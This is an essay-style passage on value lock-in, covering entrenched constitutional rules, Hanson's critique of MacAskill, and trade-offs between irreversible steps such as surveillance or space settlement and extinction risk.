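*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the feedback loop "genuinely unknown" and questions whether there is still a population uninfluenced by AI to compare with. Researchers may soon find these effects harder to measure, because a study that started in 2040 might have no such group.

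### Rules that are hard to overturn

A rule that keeps options open has to survive attempts to repeal it. Suppose the world has banned permanent laws, and 60% of voters now want to make their religion's laws permanent. If a simple majority can repeal the ban, these voters can repeal it and pass the kind of laws it was meant to prevent. But if nobody can ever repeal it, the people who wrote it have made their own opinion about what should stay open permanent.

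Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill wants enough central power to hold back change for a time and limit competition between values. That power could become the main threat to openness. MacAskill recognises part of this danger when he warns that a world committed only to a few minimal moral rules could slide into a much more thorough lock-in. For example, an authority enforcing a ban on designing obedient children might have to inspect every fertility clinic, and might later decide which school lessons count as a forbidden way to shape a child.

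One compromise is for a constitution to require a delay before any law becomes permanent, instead of protecting particular laws. It might require two votes held 40 years apart, so that many of the voters in the second would be new. This would stop people from making a law permanent during a brief surge of support, but it would not stop a movement that controlled the schools. Legal protection also works equally well for bad rules, such as the clause in the 1787 US Constitution that protected the importation of enslaved people.

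MacAskill acknowledges that refusing to lock in good values can seem reckless. Someone who believes strongly in liberal democracy, for example, may wonder why people should leave open the possibility of fascism. Whether to lock in values depends partly on how likely later generations are to know better. If they are usually wiser, an early lock-in prevents more improvements than disasters. If their views mostly drift, the case for permanently protecting a few basic rights is stronger, though the people choosing those rights could have blind spots as large as those of the Romans Williams described.

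### Irreversible steps that prevent extinction

Extinction would end all of humanity's options, so an irreversible step may be worthwhile if it greatly reduces that risk. Stocker raised this trade-off as a problem for the long reflection, and it applies to several of MacAskill's measures. Settling other star systems might help humanity survive a disaster on Earth, but it would divide up the galaxy before people had decided how to use it. A single international AGI project might prevent a dangerous race but create an organisation powerful enough to rule the world.

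Surveillance is the hardest case. Suppose anyone with a small laboratory can make a deadly virus, so the yearly risk of extinction is 1% while everyone lives on Earth. Suppose also that settling other galaxies now would remove this risk by putting some people out of the virus's reach. If people reflected for a century first, they would have a 37% chance of surviving and a 33% chance of both surviving and choosing well. If they chose immediately, they would have a 60% chance of choosing well, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that watching every laboratory reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%, but that whoever does the watching may use it to take power permanently. Reflecting for a century is then better than choosing now if the chance of such a takeover is below about 26%.

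Extinction may be less final than it seems, which would change how it compares with permanent dictatorship. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth ended. These guesses give him more reason than most people to worry about a permanent dictatorship, which might also keep out those later civilisations.

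Governments could try to make the surveillance temporary, divide control of it among several countries, or use AI that tells its operators only about evidence of a weapon. WFD's findings on emergency laws give little reason to trust an expiry date alone. Officials could point to a real danger each time the surveillance came up for renewal, and they would know more than anyone else about the people who wanted to end it.
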